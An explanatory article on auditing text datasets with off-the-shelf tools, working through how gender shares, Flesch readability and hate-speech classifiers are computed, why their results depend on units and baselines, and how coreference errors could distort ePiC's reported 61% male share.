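# Auditing a text dataset for gender skew, readability and toxicity with off-the-shelf tools: what such audits can and cannot show

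## What is an automated audit of a text dataset?

A text dataset is a collection of written passages in a common format that software can process. Researchers use text datasets to train or test language models, and their sizes vary enormously. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 154.56 billion tokens from German newspapers, books, court decisions and web text. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which language models take in text.) *ePiC* (Ghosh and Srivastava, 2021) presents 2,500 very short stories that total about 160,000 tokens, roughly the length of one long novel.

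Nobody could read the German Commons in a lifetime, so its makers need another way to find out what is in it. ePiC is small enough for one person to read in a few days, but even small datasets get used by people who did not make them. *ARN* (2023) turned ePiC's stories into a test of analogical reasoning, and *Structural Abstraction as an Inductive Bias for Non-Stationary Language Model Training* (2026) expands the dataset with stories written by a language model. Unless these later users read the whole dataset, they depend on its makers' description of it, which is also why standards for documenting datasets exist.

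An automated audit is a description of a text dataset's properties, such as gender skew, readability or toxicity, that somebody produces by running software over the text and summarising the output. The dataset's makers usually do this themselves, rather than an outside inspector, and report the results in a few sentences of the paper that announces the dataset. They use off-the-shelf software as its developers published it, without retraining it or testing it on the dataset in question. The practice is common. *MORABLES* (2025), a collection of fables for testing moral reasoning, includes a reading grade and a count of the word "man" (at least 183 occurrences). Meta published similar figures for the web-scale text used to train its language model Llama 2.

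### The tools

The crudest way to compare how often men and women appear in a text is to count pronouns. In the sentence "The nurse told Tom he could go home, and she gave him his coat," a pronoun counter finds three male pronouns and one female. Coreference resolution automatically groups expressions that refer to the same person or thing. It starts from mentions, which are names, nouns or pronouns that refer to a person. The sentence has six mentions, which fall into two groups: "the nurse" and "she", then "Tom", "he", "him" and "his". Only the grouping shows that the nurse is a woman. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of animal stories written by AI, relies on coreference resolution because a story may contain several characters, and a "she" need not refer to the bear. ePiC's stories also tend to have more than one character; *ARN* extracted an average of 2.59 from each.

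A readability formula estimates reading difficulty from surface counts. The Flesch reading ease formula, which Rudolf Flesch published in 1948, uses only the average number of words per sentence and of syllables per word. Longer sentences and words lower the score, so a higher score means easier text. "The cat sat on the mat" scores 116, while a 13-word sentence with 24 syllables scores 37.5. By convention, a score between 60 and 70 means plain English that 13- to 15-year-olds can follow. Scores can go above 100, to a maximum of 121.22, and below 0, with no lower limit.

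A toxicity classifier is a model that gives a text a score or a label for rudeness, abuse or hate, based on the labels in its training data. The ePiC audit uses the classifier from *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* by Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017). They searched Twitter for tweets containing terms from a hate-speech lexicon, drew a random sample of about 25,000, and asked at least three crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) to label each tweet as hate speech, as offensive but not hateful, or as neither. This gave 24,802 tweets with a majority label. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that turns weighted features of a text into a probability. Most of the features are words and short sequences of words, but they also include a modified Flesch score, so the audit's toxicity classifier uses a version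 of its readability measure.

### The ePiC audit

ePiC ("Employing Proverbs in Context") is a benchmark dataset, or standard test, for language models. It tests whether a model can connect a proverb with a story that illustrates it when the two share hardly any words. Ghosh and Srivastava had 166 crowd workers write the stories, ten for each of 250 proverbs. The stories average about four sentences and 64 tokens. One task is to pick the right proverb for a story and mark which parts of the two correspond. Others are to write a story for a given proverb and topic, and to find stories with similar motifs.

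Ghosh and Srivastava also described the stories with ready-made tools. Of the gendered mentions, 61% were male and 39% female. Male mentions were the majority in 48% of the stories and female mentions in 26%, while the remaining 26% had no majority. The mean Flesch reading ease was 66.5, which is in the plain-English band, and scores for single stories ranged from 112.1 (easiest) to -41.5 (hardest). The classifier of Davidson and colleagues found no hate speech.

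The audit includes nothing else, and readers have to open the paper to find it. The dataset's public web page, *What is ePiC?* by Ghosh and Srivastava, describes the stories and the tasks but gives none of these figures.

### How to count a tool's errors

Any tool that sorts texts into "yes" and "no" can mark a text it should have left alone or miss one it should have marked. The usual measures of error are all calculated from one table of counts, and Davidson and colleagues published enough about their classifier to fill one in. Here are their rates scaled to 10,000 tweets, 500 of which (5%) are hate speech by the majority vote of the human coders.

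| | Marked as hate speech | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 305 | 195 | 500 |
| Not hate speech | 388 | 9,112 | 9,500 |
| Total | 693 | 9,307 | 10,000 |

*Recall* is the share of true cases that the tool finds (305 out of 500, or 61%). *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that the tool correctly leaves unmarked (9,112 out of 9,500, or 96%). *Precision* is the share of marked cases that are true cases (305 out of 693, or 44%). Precision depends on how common hate speech is because it combines counts from both rows of the table, while recall and specificity each use only one row. With 50 hateful tweets instead of 500, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of about 7%.

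Most of the 388 false alarms are tweets that the coders found offensive but not hateful. The classifier wrongly labelled about 5% of all such tweets as hate speech, compared with 2% of the innocuous ones. The "true" labels in this table are majority votes by at least three coders per tweet. A majority saw hate speech in 5% of tweets, but all the coders saw it in only 1.3%.

Many classifiers return a score, and the counts also depend on the *threshold*, the score above which a text counts as toxic. Raising the threshold marks fewer texts as toxic, so recall cannot rise and specificity cannot fall. Precision tends to rise too, but it may not. If the threshold is so high that no text exceeds it, specificity is perfect and recall is zero. Gienapp and colleagues used a classifier that scores German text from 0 to 7 and treated everything up to 3 as non-toxic. The classifier of Davidson and colleagues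 has no single threshold because it assigns whichever label has the highest probability. Perspective, a free Google service that closes at the end of 2026, became the usual tool for measuring toxicity in research. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers chose thresholds for it study by study and often did not report them.

### Construct and validity

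All of these measures compare a tool with human labels, but they don't test whether the labels capture what an auditor wants to know. Social scientists call the property one wants to measure, such as toxicity or reading difficulty, a *construct*, and distinguish it from the score that a tool gives. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain the idea with socioeconomic status. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they infer it from something they can observe, such as income. This works tolerably for a chief executive and a barista, but it understates the status of an artist with a large fortune and a small income, even if researchers record the income accurately.

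*Validity* is the degree to which a score supports a claim about the construct. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is a matter of degree, to be argued for with several kinds of evidence, and they distinguish seven aspects of it. Face validity means only that the scores look plausible. Content validity means that the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. Convergent validity means that the scores agree with other, already validated measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity means that they aren't picking up a different construct. Predictive, hypothesis and consequential validity concern what the scores are good for and what happens when people use them.

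Their example of a discriminant failure comes from American healthcare. Several systems chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs, assuming that cost reflects need. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Black patients had very different costs from white patients with comparable needs because the two groups had different access to care, so the prediction partly measured access.

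Validity is easy to confuse with reliability, which Jacobs and Wallach define as getting similar outputs from similar inputs. A readability formula is almost perfectly reliable, since the same text and the same way of counting syllables always give the same score, but this doesn't show that the score reflects difficulty. Classifiers are also reliable as long as nobody changes them. Google retrained Perspective without version numbers, and Hartmann and colleagues describe how one collection of prompts received 49% fewer "toxic" labels when researchers scored it again later.

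Good recall and precision don't establish that a classifier is a valid measure of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues point out that when a benchmark's labels follow the same scheme as a classifier's training labels, agreement between the classifier and the benchmark shows that the classifier follows the scheme. The scheme could still represent toxicity poorly. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that anyone who uses a measuring instrument in a new context has to examine its validity again there.

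### From text to claim in four steps

In an automated audit of a text dataset, an auditor chooses a construct to measure, runs a tool, aggregates the outputs and states a conclusion. This is close to the scheme of Wallach and colleagues, who start from a broad concept, narrow it to an explicit definition, build an instrument to fit the definition, apply it, and then question the results. The order is different with an off-the-shelf tool, because the instrument already exists and has a definition built into it, so choosing the tool largely fixes the construct.

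ePiC shows how this goes. Ghosh and Srivastava chose the balance of men and women, reading difficulty and hate speech. By taking the classifier of Davidson and colleagues they also took over its definition, on which hate speech is language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to insult or humiliate its members. Language that is merely offensive falls outside it. A story full of swearing could pass through a perfect version of this classifier and still count, correctly, as free of hate speech.

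The tools then produced a gender for each mention, a series of Flesch scores and a set of hate-speech labels. There can be thousands of these outputs, so the next step is to summarize them, which can be done in more than one way. The sentence about the nurse and Tom is 75% male by pronouns, 67% male by mentions and 50% male by persons. Ghosh and Srivastava summarized gender both over all mentions, of which 61% were male, and by the majority within each story. Excluding stories without a majority, 65% were mostly male. They reported difficulty as a mean and a range, and the hate-speech count was zero. Gienapp and colleagues, who had far more text, scored a sample of up to 10,000 paragraphs from each source and reported how many received each grade on the toxicity scale. On average, 95% scored 0, and none scored above 3.

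In the last step, the auditor turns the summary into a claim, and the tool doesn't help with this. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people whose job is to evaluate AI systems for harms such as stereotyping. One of them complained that after using a ready-made instrument "you end up with a number" and must then decide at what point it becomes a problem. Gienapp and colleagues decided that their collection contains only minimal amounts of toxic content. Because a classifier labelled 80.5% of the paragraphs neutral in sentiment, they also concluded that the text prevents systematic sentiment bias in models, although the labels describe only the paragraphs.

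For gender, the claim also needs a baseline, since 61% is a skew only in comparison with some other share. In their ethics section, Ghosh and Srivastava compare their 61 to 39 split with a roughly equal balance of men and women. The right baseline is less obvious for other kinds of text. *Fair Play in the Newsroom* (2025) includes a machine-made report on a year of the German newspaper taz, in which 61% of the 91,639 mentions are also male. An auditor could compare that figure with an even split, or with the share of men among the politicians, athletes and executives the newspaper had to cover. The second comparison might show a much smaller skew or none.

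## How are men and women counted in a text?

Before an auditor can compare a dataset with a baseline, they need a figure for the share of men and women in it. To get one, they have to decide which words reveal a person's gender, and whether to add up words, people or documents. Take this invented story:

> Anna Berg ran a bakery with her brother Tom. She baked the bread herself, and he sold it. One morning two men, Paul Reed and Sam Cole, asked for a job. Berg hired Reed, but she never saw Cole again.

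A reader finds one woman and three men. Depending on the method, the same four sentences come out anywhere from 20% to 100% male.

### Counting pronouns

A pronoun counter splits the text into words and looks each one up in two short lists, usually "he, him, his, himself" and "she, her, hers, herself". In the bakery story it finds four female pronouns ("her", "she", "herself" and "she") and one male pronoun ("he"), so 20% of the pronouns it counts are male. Most of the pronouns refer to Anna Berg, the main character, and none refer to Reed or Cole.

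This method takes little enough computing to run over hundreds of millions of documents, and anyone can check the result by hand. But it misses first-person narrators and anyone whom a text mentions only by name or job. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026), language models wrote 9,600 stories about people of a stated gender, and 15.9% of the stories were in the first person with no gendered pronouns.

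### Counting words from a list

Adding nouns to the lists catches some people whom pronouns miss. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues, 2024) uses nine English words for each gender: the pronouns plus "he's", "man", "men", "boy" and "boys", and their female counterparts. This list also counts "men" in the bakery story, which makes the story 33% male. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), a study of chatbots that play professionals, uses 17 male and 18 female terms, including "brother", which brings the story to 43% male. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) uses 139 masculine terms, including "duke" and "baron".

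Adding words to a list doesn't always improve the count, because words differ in how they are used. "Guys" often addresses a mixed group and "gals" is much rarer, so adding both mostly raises the male count. "Man" can mean a male person or humanity, or it can be an exclamation ("oh man"). *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026), a study of fiction, used three language models to label the sense of "man" and "men" where they occur, and checked a sample against human labels. Word lists also don't distinguish whom a word describes. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* acknowledges that its list picks up words for clients, relatives and people in quotations, and that a response with no listed word isn't necessarily gender-neutral.

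Some word lists leave out pronouns. *The Gender-GAP Pipeline* (Muller, Alastruey and colleagues, 2023) was designed to work in 55 languages, so its list starts from about 30 English nouns for people and relatives, such as "woman", "dad" and "parent". A list like this matches only "brother" and "men" in the bakery story, so the story is counted as 100% male.

The choice of which words to count matters for real text too. In 100,000 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, Muller and colleagues found slightly more feminine nouns (0.120% of all words) than masculine ones (0.115%). Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *ROBBIE*, counted pronouns in a much larger part of Common Crawl and found that 1.8 times as many documents contained a "he" word as a "she" word. The samples and units also differ, but I think the choice of words more likely explains the different results.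 Web pages may, for example, often mention mothers and still devote more sentences to men.

### Grouping mentions by person

Neither method shows how many people a text contains. Coreference resolution can, and Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2025), in *taz2024full*, applied it to more than 1.8 million articles that the German newspaper taz published between 1980 and 2024. They adapted a pipeline (a chain of programs, each working on the output of the one before) that they had built for English news a year earlier. If every program works perfectly, the bakery story passes through it like this:

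1. A named-entity recogniser, which finds names and sorts them into people, places and so on, picks out "Anna Berg", "Tom", "Paul Reed", "Sam Cole" and the later surnames. The pipeline also collects general nouns such as "mother" and "man".
2. Names that share a part become one person, so "Berg" joins "Anna Berg".
3. A coreference program links "her", "she", "herself" and the second "she" to Anna Berg, and "he" to Tom.
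4. Each person gets a gender from their pronouns. In the English version, more than 70% of them must be feminine for a woman or masculine for a man. The German version goes by the person's main pronoun.
5. The German version drops everyone who has no linked pronoun. Reed and Cole disappear, although the story calls them men. (The English version keeps such people but labels their gender undefined.)

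Two people remain, Anna Berg and Tom, so the story is 50% male when counted by people. It is 25% male when counted by mentions, because Anna Berg is mentioned six times and Tom twice.

The 70% rule matters when a person's pronouns conflict, which can happen if the merging goes wrong. If the story had called the brother "Tom Berg", the shared surname could have caused the siblings to be merged into one person with four feminine pronouns and one masculine. Both versions would count this person as a woman, because 80% of the pronouns are feminine. With one more "he", the share would fall to 67%, and the English version would leave the gender undefined while the German version would still count a woman.

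Here are all the counts for the story, with two that a careful reader would make by hand:

| What the auditor counts | Female | Male | Male share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Mentions of people with a linked pronoun | 6 | 2 | 25% |
| Words from the nine-word lists | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| Words from a list with family terms | 4 | 3 | 43% |
| People with a linked pronoun | 1 | 1 | 50% |
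| All mentions, by hand | 6 | 7 | 54% |
| All people, by hand | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Nouns for people and relatives only | 0 | 2 | 100% |

All the rows are correct counts, and an auditor who reports "the share of men" without naming the unit could mean any of them. The 61% in the *ePiC* audit is a share of mentions, from a coreference pipeline that Ghosh and Srivastava don't name.

Urchs and colleagues count both the people named and their mentions, because an article that mentions one woman ten times differs from one that mentions ten men once each. For 2023 they count 9,088 men and 8,073 women, so 53% of the people are men. Men receive 60,008 of the 109,634 mentions, or 55%, an average of 6.6 mentions per man compared with 6.1 per woman.

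These figures leave out the many people mentioned without a linked pronoun. Across the whole corpus, 83% of articles mention specific individuals, but the averages in the 2023 report imply that only about 10,300 of that year's 26,357 articles (39%) contain anyone with a linked pronoun. If taz mentions men by name alone more often than women, as in a list of footballers or ministers, the true share of men is higher than 53%.

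### Four meanings of gender

The methods also use different definitions of gender. Cao and Daumé (2020), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, distinguish four meanings of the word.

*Grammatical gender* sorts nouns into classes, and other words must agree with the noun's class. In Italian, "il libro" ("the book") is masculine, though it has nothing to do with men. Linguists generally hold that English has no grammatical gender.

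*Lexical gender* is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother" or "Mrs." An expression has *referential gender* only when it refers to a particular person and marks their gender, as "she" does when it refers to Anna Berg. In "Every son loves his parents", "son" has lexical gender but no referential gender, because it doesn't refer to a particular son.

*Social gender* covers the roles and traits that a society attaches to men and women. Many people who hear "My cousin is a librarian" picture a woman, although neither the grammar nor the meaning of "cousin" specifies the cousin's gender.

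None of the four corresponds exactly to another. For example, some men who perform in drag are called "she" on stage and "he" off it, so their referential gender changes with the context.

Counting nouns from a list measures lexical gender. Counting pronouns mostly measures referential gender, but it also includes the "his" in "Every son loves his parents", which refers to no particular person. The taz pipeline comes closest to measuring referential gender because it ties each pronoun to a particular person. None of these methods measures how people understand their own gender, so Urchs and colleagues write that they "assume" it from pronouns. Their analysis has only two gender categories. They searched the corpus for newly coined German pronouns, which some non-binary people use, and found them in only five texts.

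In English, non-binary people often use "they" as their pronoun, but the word also refers to more than one person or thing, and a pronoun counter can't distinguish these uses.

### Counting documents

Makers of very large datasets often report, for each kind of pronoun, the share of documents that contain at least one. Meta did this for the English text used to train Llama 2. Wang and Levy (2024) did it in *BeanCounter* for a dataset of company filings to the American financial regulator, and Esiobu and colleagues did it for four common sources of training text.

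| Text | She | He | They | He:She ratio | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 training text | 28.45% | 50.73% | 86.38% | 1.78 | documents with gendered pronouns |
| BeanCounter | 29.81% | 48.51% | 93.76% | 1.63 | documents with gendered pronouns |
| Common Crawl | 26.58% | 47.86% | 71.04% | 1.80 | all documents |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 23.63% | 52.53% | 65.19% | 2.22 | all documents |
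| English Wikipedia | 14.37% | 39.45% | 33.90% | 2.75 | all documents |
| HackerNews (technology news site) | 7.23% | 27.33% | 59.87% | 3.78 | all documents |

The first two rows are easy to misread because their "gendered pronouns" evidently include "they", "them" and "their". Meta counts 75.23% of documents as having gendered pronouns and gives the other percentages within that group. If every document in the group contained "he" or "she" words, the shares for "he" and "she" would add up to at least 100%, since a document with both counts twice. They add up to only 79%, so at least 21% of the group must contain neither. The same sum for BeanCounter is 78%, so the same holds there.

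This affects comparisons between rows. "She" words occur in 21.4% of *all* documents in Llama 2's training text, not 28.45%. That is below the figure for Common Crawl, although it appears higher in the table. The ratio of "he" to "she" avoids the problem because the denominator cancels out.

One weakness of the ratio is that it depends on document length. Suppose that two thirds of all gendered pronouns are male and that they are distributed at random. If each document has one such pronoun, twice as many documents contain "he" as "she". If each has five, 99.6% contain "he" and 86.8% contain "she", so the ratio falls to 1.15, although the balance of pronouns hasn't changed. The effect is weaker in real text, where several pronouns often refer to the same person, but a document ratio of 1.8 still can't be converted into a share of mentions such as ePiC's 61%.

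Separate figures for "he" and "she" also don't show whether men and women appear in the same document. *Fair Play in the Newsroom* reports that many taz articles refer only to men or only to women. An auditor could show this by sorting documents into those that refer only to men, only to women, to both or to neither.

### Why "female" can be more common than "male"

Esiobu and colleagues found the word "female" in 3.49% of Common Crawl documents and "male" in only 2.70%, even though "he" words are far more widespread than "she" words. Wikipedia (3.75% and 2.50%), BeanCounter and Llama 2's training text show the same pattern, but in HackerNews "male" is slightly more common than "female".

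Esiobu and colleagues suggest that writers treat men as the default and mention gender mainly when someone departs from it. A journalist may call a woman "a female pilot" but a man just "a pilot". If they are right, a high count of "female" reflects male dominance, and an auditor would be wrong to read it as a sign of balance. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Text from clothes shops and medical pages could also raise the count.

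Among BeanCounter filings with any word for gender or sex, about 67.7% contain "feminine" and 67.5% contain "masculine", while only 25% contain "female". The first two figures are probably so close because contracts often contain boilerplate saying that masculine words include the feminine, in which case most of these matches don't refer to anyone.

### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish or German, every noun has a grammatical gender, so an auditor has to separate nouns for people from nouns for things. Even a noun for a person may have a grammatical gender that doesn't match the person's. The German "Mädchen" (girl) is neuter, and the Spanish "la persona" (person) is feminine for everybody. Muller and colleagues therefore had native speakers translate their nouns and sort them by meaning, with a third class for words that don't specify a gender. Some words are still ambiguous,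 such as Spanish "padres", which means either fathers or parents, and Vietnamese "ba", which means both "father" and "three". Because the lists and the languages differ so much, Muller and colleagues advise against comparing the resulting percentages between languages.

Derner and colleagues instead asked a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to find every noun and pronoun in a Spanish sentence and label it as masculine or feminine, and as referring to a person or not. The model got 89% of the words right in 100 sentences that the researchers had labelled by hand. They then used it on samples of 1,000 Spanish sentences and used the nine-word lists on the English versions of those sentences.

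In a sample of European Parliament debates, 53% of all the Spanish nouns and pronouns were masculine, which reflects Spanish grammar. Of the 677 that referred to people, 80% were masculine. In the English version of the same sentences, the word lists found 32 male and 23 female words, or 58% male. Across all the samples, the male-to-female ratio ranged from about 1:1 to 3.4:1 in English and from about 4:1 to 6:1 in Spanish.

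This doesn't mean that the Spanish versions are about more men. The English lists have no entry for "colleague" or "president", so they caught only 55 words, while Spanish marks gender on many such nouns. Spanish also traditionally uses the masculine plural for mixed groups, so "doctores" counts as male even if half the doctors are women. Derner and colleagues defend counting these plurals as male because the convention itself makes women less visible. That is reasonable if the audit is meant to measure how visible women are in the language, but the figure then can't be used to estimate how many men the text describes.

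### Skewed compared with what?

Gender skew can only be measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse its direction. For example, if 80% of the nurses in a set of hospital stories are women, the stories are skewed towards women by 30 percentage points relative to an even split. But if the stories come from a country where 88% of nurses are women, they are skewed towards men by 8 points relative to the profession.

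An even split makes most sense as a baseline where writers are free to choose, as ePiC's crowd workers were when they invented their characters. *Fair Play in the Newsroom* uses this baseline explicitly and adds a tolerance, with the ratio of women to men allowed to range from 0.75 to 1.25. Men may therefore make up between 44% and 57% of the total, which allows a slightly larger majority of men than of women. ePiC's 61% would fall outside this range, and the 55% of mentions in taz in 2023 would fall inside it.

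The general population is usually so evenly split between men and women that the split hardly changes the result. It matters when a text is about a particular population, such as soldiers or nursing home residents.

An auditor can compare texts about work with employment statistics. Gadhia and colleagues compare their stories with the share of women in each occupation in the United States, but they call this a reference point, not a target. A dataset that matched it would reproduce the existing division of labour. Employment statistics are counts of people, so an auditor should compare them with a share of people, not of mentions. The overall gender balance of a dataset can also differ from the balance within occupations. In a training dataset that Gadhia and colleagues examined, female words outnumber male ones by 7.7%, yet mentions of the occupations they studied are mostly male.

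The remaining option is to compare a text with others of its kind. BeanCounter's ratio of 1.63 is lower than that of any other text in the table above, so it leans towards women by the standard of other training text, although Wang and Levy are right that "he" is over-represented compared with an even split. A newspaper can also be compared with its own earlier issues. *Fair Play in the Newsroom*, which uses an extended version of the taz pipeline, counts 16,057 men and 7,523 women for 2004, so 68% of the people were men. The 2023 figure of 53% is 15 points lower. Such comparisons only show whether a text is unusual, so if every newspaper neglects women to the same degree, comparing them will not reveal a skew.

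## How wrong can a gender count be, and in which direction?

ePiC's male share of 61% is 11 percentage points above an even split. *ePiC* used an off-the-shelf neural coreference pipeline to get this figure and reports no check of the output, so some of the skew could come from the tool rather than the stories. How much comes from the tool depends mainly on whether it makes more mistakes with one gender than with the other.

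### Equal and unequal errors

Suppose a text mentions men 1,000 times and women 1,000 times. A poor tool that misses 30% of both finds 700 of each and correctly reports a male share of 50%. A better tool that misses 10% of the mentions of men and 20% of the mentions of women finds 900 and 800, and reports a male share of 52.9%.

When a pipeline misses mentions, the measured ratio of men to women is the true ratio multiplied by recall for men divided by recall for women. For missed mentions to make an even split look like 61 to 39, recall for women would have to be about 64% (39/61) of recall for men. For example, if the pipeline found 90% of the male mentions in ePiC, it would have to find only 58% of the female ones.

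Tools also label some men as women and some women as men. Even if both errors occur at the same rate, they pull the measured share towards 50%, because more members of the larger group are mislabelled. With 10% of each group swapped, a text that is 80% male appears to be 74% male. At that rate, ePiC's measured male share of 61% would correspond to a true share of about 64%.

### Tests of coreference systems

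Most published tests of how coreference systems perform by gender date from 2018 to 2021. Those systems are now outdated, but ePiC is from 2021, so its pipeline probably belongs to the same generation.

Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) wrote 720 sentences, called Winogender schemas, for *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Each contains a person with an occupation, another person and a pronoun that refers to one of them. In one sentence, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", and "she" is the paramedic. In a paired sentence, "she" was already dead, so "she" is the passenger. Every sentence has versions with "he", "she" and "they", and changing the pronoun never changes whom it refers to. For 718 of the 720 sentences, most crowd workers chose the intended person.

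The three systems did worse. The oldest, a set of handwritten rules from 2011, gave different answers for "he" and "she" in 68% of the sentence pairs, compared with 28% for a statistical system and 13% for a neural one. The rule-based system linked 72% of male pronouns to the occupation but only 29% of female ones, when both figures should have been 50%. The errors followed stereotypes and exaggerated them. Although 38.5% of American managers were women at the time, none of the systems linked "she" to the manager.

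WinoBias, a test that Jieyu Zhao and colleagues published the same year, has 3,160 similar sentences, each with two occupations. In some, grammar alone determines which person the pronoun refers to, so comparing them with the rest can show whether a system relies on stereotypes when grammar doesn't help. According to Rudinger and colleagues, Zhao's team also showed that adding gender-swapped copies of the training text reduces the bias.

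Systems may make more errors on invented sentences than on ordinary text. *Mind the GAP* (Webster, Recasens and colleagues, 2018) took its examples from Wikipedia instead. Its dataset, GAP, has 8,908 pairs of an ambiguous pronoun and a name it may refer to, with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. All four systems tested had a higher F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is low if either is low, on masculine pronouns. The best system scored 67.2% on masculine pronouns and 62.2% on feminine ones, and the worst scored 55.4% and 45.5%.

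The same four systems behaved differently on OntoNotes, the text collection their developers had trained them on. One did better on feminine pronouns (53.2%, against 47.7% for masculine). The system with the smallest gender gap on GAP had the largest on OntoNotes, with 68.9% for masculine pronouns and 51.9% for feminine. So an auditor can't assume that a gap measured on one kind of text holds for another.

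GAP is also limited as evidence about counting because both candidate names in each example have the same gender. A system that links "she" to the wrong woman gets the example wrong, but the number of female mentions may not change.

For *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky (2021) searched Wikipedia and medical papers for real sentences in which a pronoun refers to someone with an occupation. SpanBERT, then one of the best systems, scored 65.1% on the 1,720 sentences that people had checked. Its score was 10.2 points higher for masculine pronouns than for feminine ones. After further training on sentences that contradict stereotypes, the gap fell to 5.8 points.

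GICoref, the test by Cao and Daumé, covers people whom the other tests mostly leave out. Its 95 documents are Wikipedia articles about non-binary people, articles from LGBTQ periodicals, and fan fiction. The best of five systems reached an F1 of 34.3%. Another scored 34.2%, compared with 60% on a standard test. All five still found at least 95% of the "he" and "she" pronouns, though they often failed to link them to the right person.

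### A gender count checked stage by stage

These tests score links between words, and an auditor needs to know the error in a count. The fullest published analysis of a gender count in regular use concerns the Gender Gap Tracker, which monitors how often seven Canadian news sites quote men and women. Torabi Asr, Mazraeh and colleagues (2021), in *The Gender Gap Tracker*, describe its stages:

1. A parser finds quotations and their speakers.
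2. A named-entity recogniser finds people's names.
3. A coreference program groups the mentions of each person.
4. The Tracker looks up each name's gender in databases. The developers had tried using pronouns, but many groups of mentions don't contain one.
5. The Tracker matches each quotation to a person. It ignores quotations whose speaker it can't match, such as a "she said" in which "she" has no link to a name.

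An annotator labelled 98 articles by hand, a second one checked the labels, and the developers compared them with the Tracker's output.

| What the Tracker looks for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations (at least 30% of the wording matched) | 84.6% | 82.7% |
| Quotations (at least 80% matched) | 77.0% | 75.2% |
| Women mentioned | 72.4% | 77.6% |
| Men mentioned | 77.4% | 92.1% |
| Women quoted | 94.6% | 64.6% |
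| Men quoted | 87.7% | 76.5% |

The Tracker picked the right speaker for about 86% of the quotations it found. It misses a larger share of women than of men, both among people mentioned and among people quoted, but the effect on the final male share is small. Among people mentioned, that share is 74.3% in the annotators' labels and 74.8% in the Tracker's output. Among people quoted, the figures are 72.5% and 75.2%. A count depends on recall divided by precision, and for people mentioned, precision is also lower for women than for men. False alarms therefore offset many of the missed women, which keeps the two figures for people mentioned close.

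There are three reasons to treat these numbers with caution. First, the recalls for women don't match the other figures in the same table, which imply 84.4% for women mentioned and 72.4% for women quoted, so the true gaps may be narrower. Second, the raw counts are puzzling because they come to about 115 people per article, while *Gender Bias in the News* (Rao and Taboada, 2021) reports 2.9 million people in 612,343 articles from the same Tracker, or fewer than five per article. Third, the developers chose test articles in which the Tracker had found that women made up less than 30% of the people quoted, which favours articles where it had missed some women.

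Torabi Asr and colleagues noticed the lower recall for women and looked for a cause. They checked the gender labels of the 100 most-quoted men and the 100 most-quoted women in each of 24 months, and found that only 264 of 195,305 quotations had the wrong label. Most errors in the women's list were ambiguous names or men with names such as Ashley or Robin. Most errors in the men's list were not people, such as the investment firm Raymond James.

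This check has two weaknesses. It covers only people the Tracker had already found, so it can't reveal the women the Tracker missed. Those people are also famous, and the developers regularly correct such names by hand. The developers infer from the check that the Tracker slightly overcounts quotations from women. The hand-labelled articles suggest that it undercounts them, and by a much larger amount. Neither error undermines the Tracker's main finding that about 71% of the people quoted are men.

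### Could errors explain ePiC's 61%?

The next table shows how each published gap would affect a gender count of a text that mentions men and women equally often, if the scores were recalls. This is only a rough reading, because the GAP and OntoNotes scores are F1, the Winogender figures are the shares of pronouns linked to the occupation, and the two SpanBERT scores are estimates from the overall score and the gap.

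| System and test | Men | Women | Women ÷ men | Parity would appear as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based system (2011), Winogender | 72% | 29% | 0.40 | 71% male |
| Neural system (2017), OntoNotes | 68.9% | 51.9% | 0.75 | 57% male |
| Rule-based system (2013), GAP | 55.4% | 45.5% | 0.82 | 55% male |
| Gender Gap Tracker, people mentioned | 92.1% | 77.6% | 0.84 | 54% male |
| Gender Gap Tracker, people quoted | 76.5% | 64.6% | 0.84 | 54% male |
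| SpanBERT (2020), Levy and colleagues | 67% | 57% | 0.85 | 54% male |
| Neural system (2016), Winogender | 87% | 80% | 0.92 | 52% male |
| Neural system (2017), GAP | 67.2% | 62.2% | 0.93 | 52% male |
| Rule-based system (2013), OntoNotes | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1.12 | 47% male |

Only the 2011 system falls below the ratio of 0.64 that would make an even gender split appear as 61%. That system was rule-based, while ePiC's pipeline was neural, and the system's low ratio came from sentences that Rudinger and colleagues had designed to expose bias.

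Counts of mentions by gender are also more reliable than the links between mentions, because a pronoun shows its gender even when the tool links it to the wrong person. Suppose that a text mentions men and women equally often. Half of all mentions are pronouns, which the tool always finds, and the other half are names and nouns, whose gender it can identify only through a link to a pronoun. If the tool makes 90% of those links for men, it would have to make only 21% of them for women to produce a count that is 61% male.

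So tool error is unlikely to explain all of the male skew measured in ePiC's stories, but the skew's true size is less certain. If the pipeline had the widest gap of any neural system in the table, a measured 61% would correspond to a true share of 54%. If it instead favoured women as much as the rule-based system did on OntoNotes, the true share would be 64%. Most of the published gaps favour men, so 61% is more likely to be too high than too low. Narrowing the range much further would require either the pipeline's name or a hand-labelled sample of the stories, and the sample would also allow a correction.

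### Systems of 2025 and 2026

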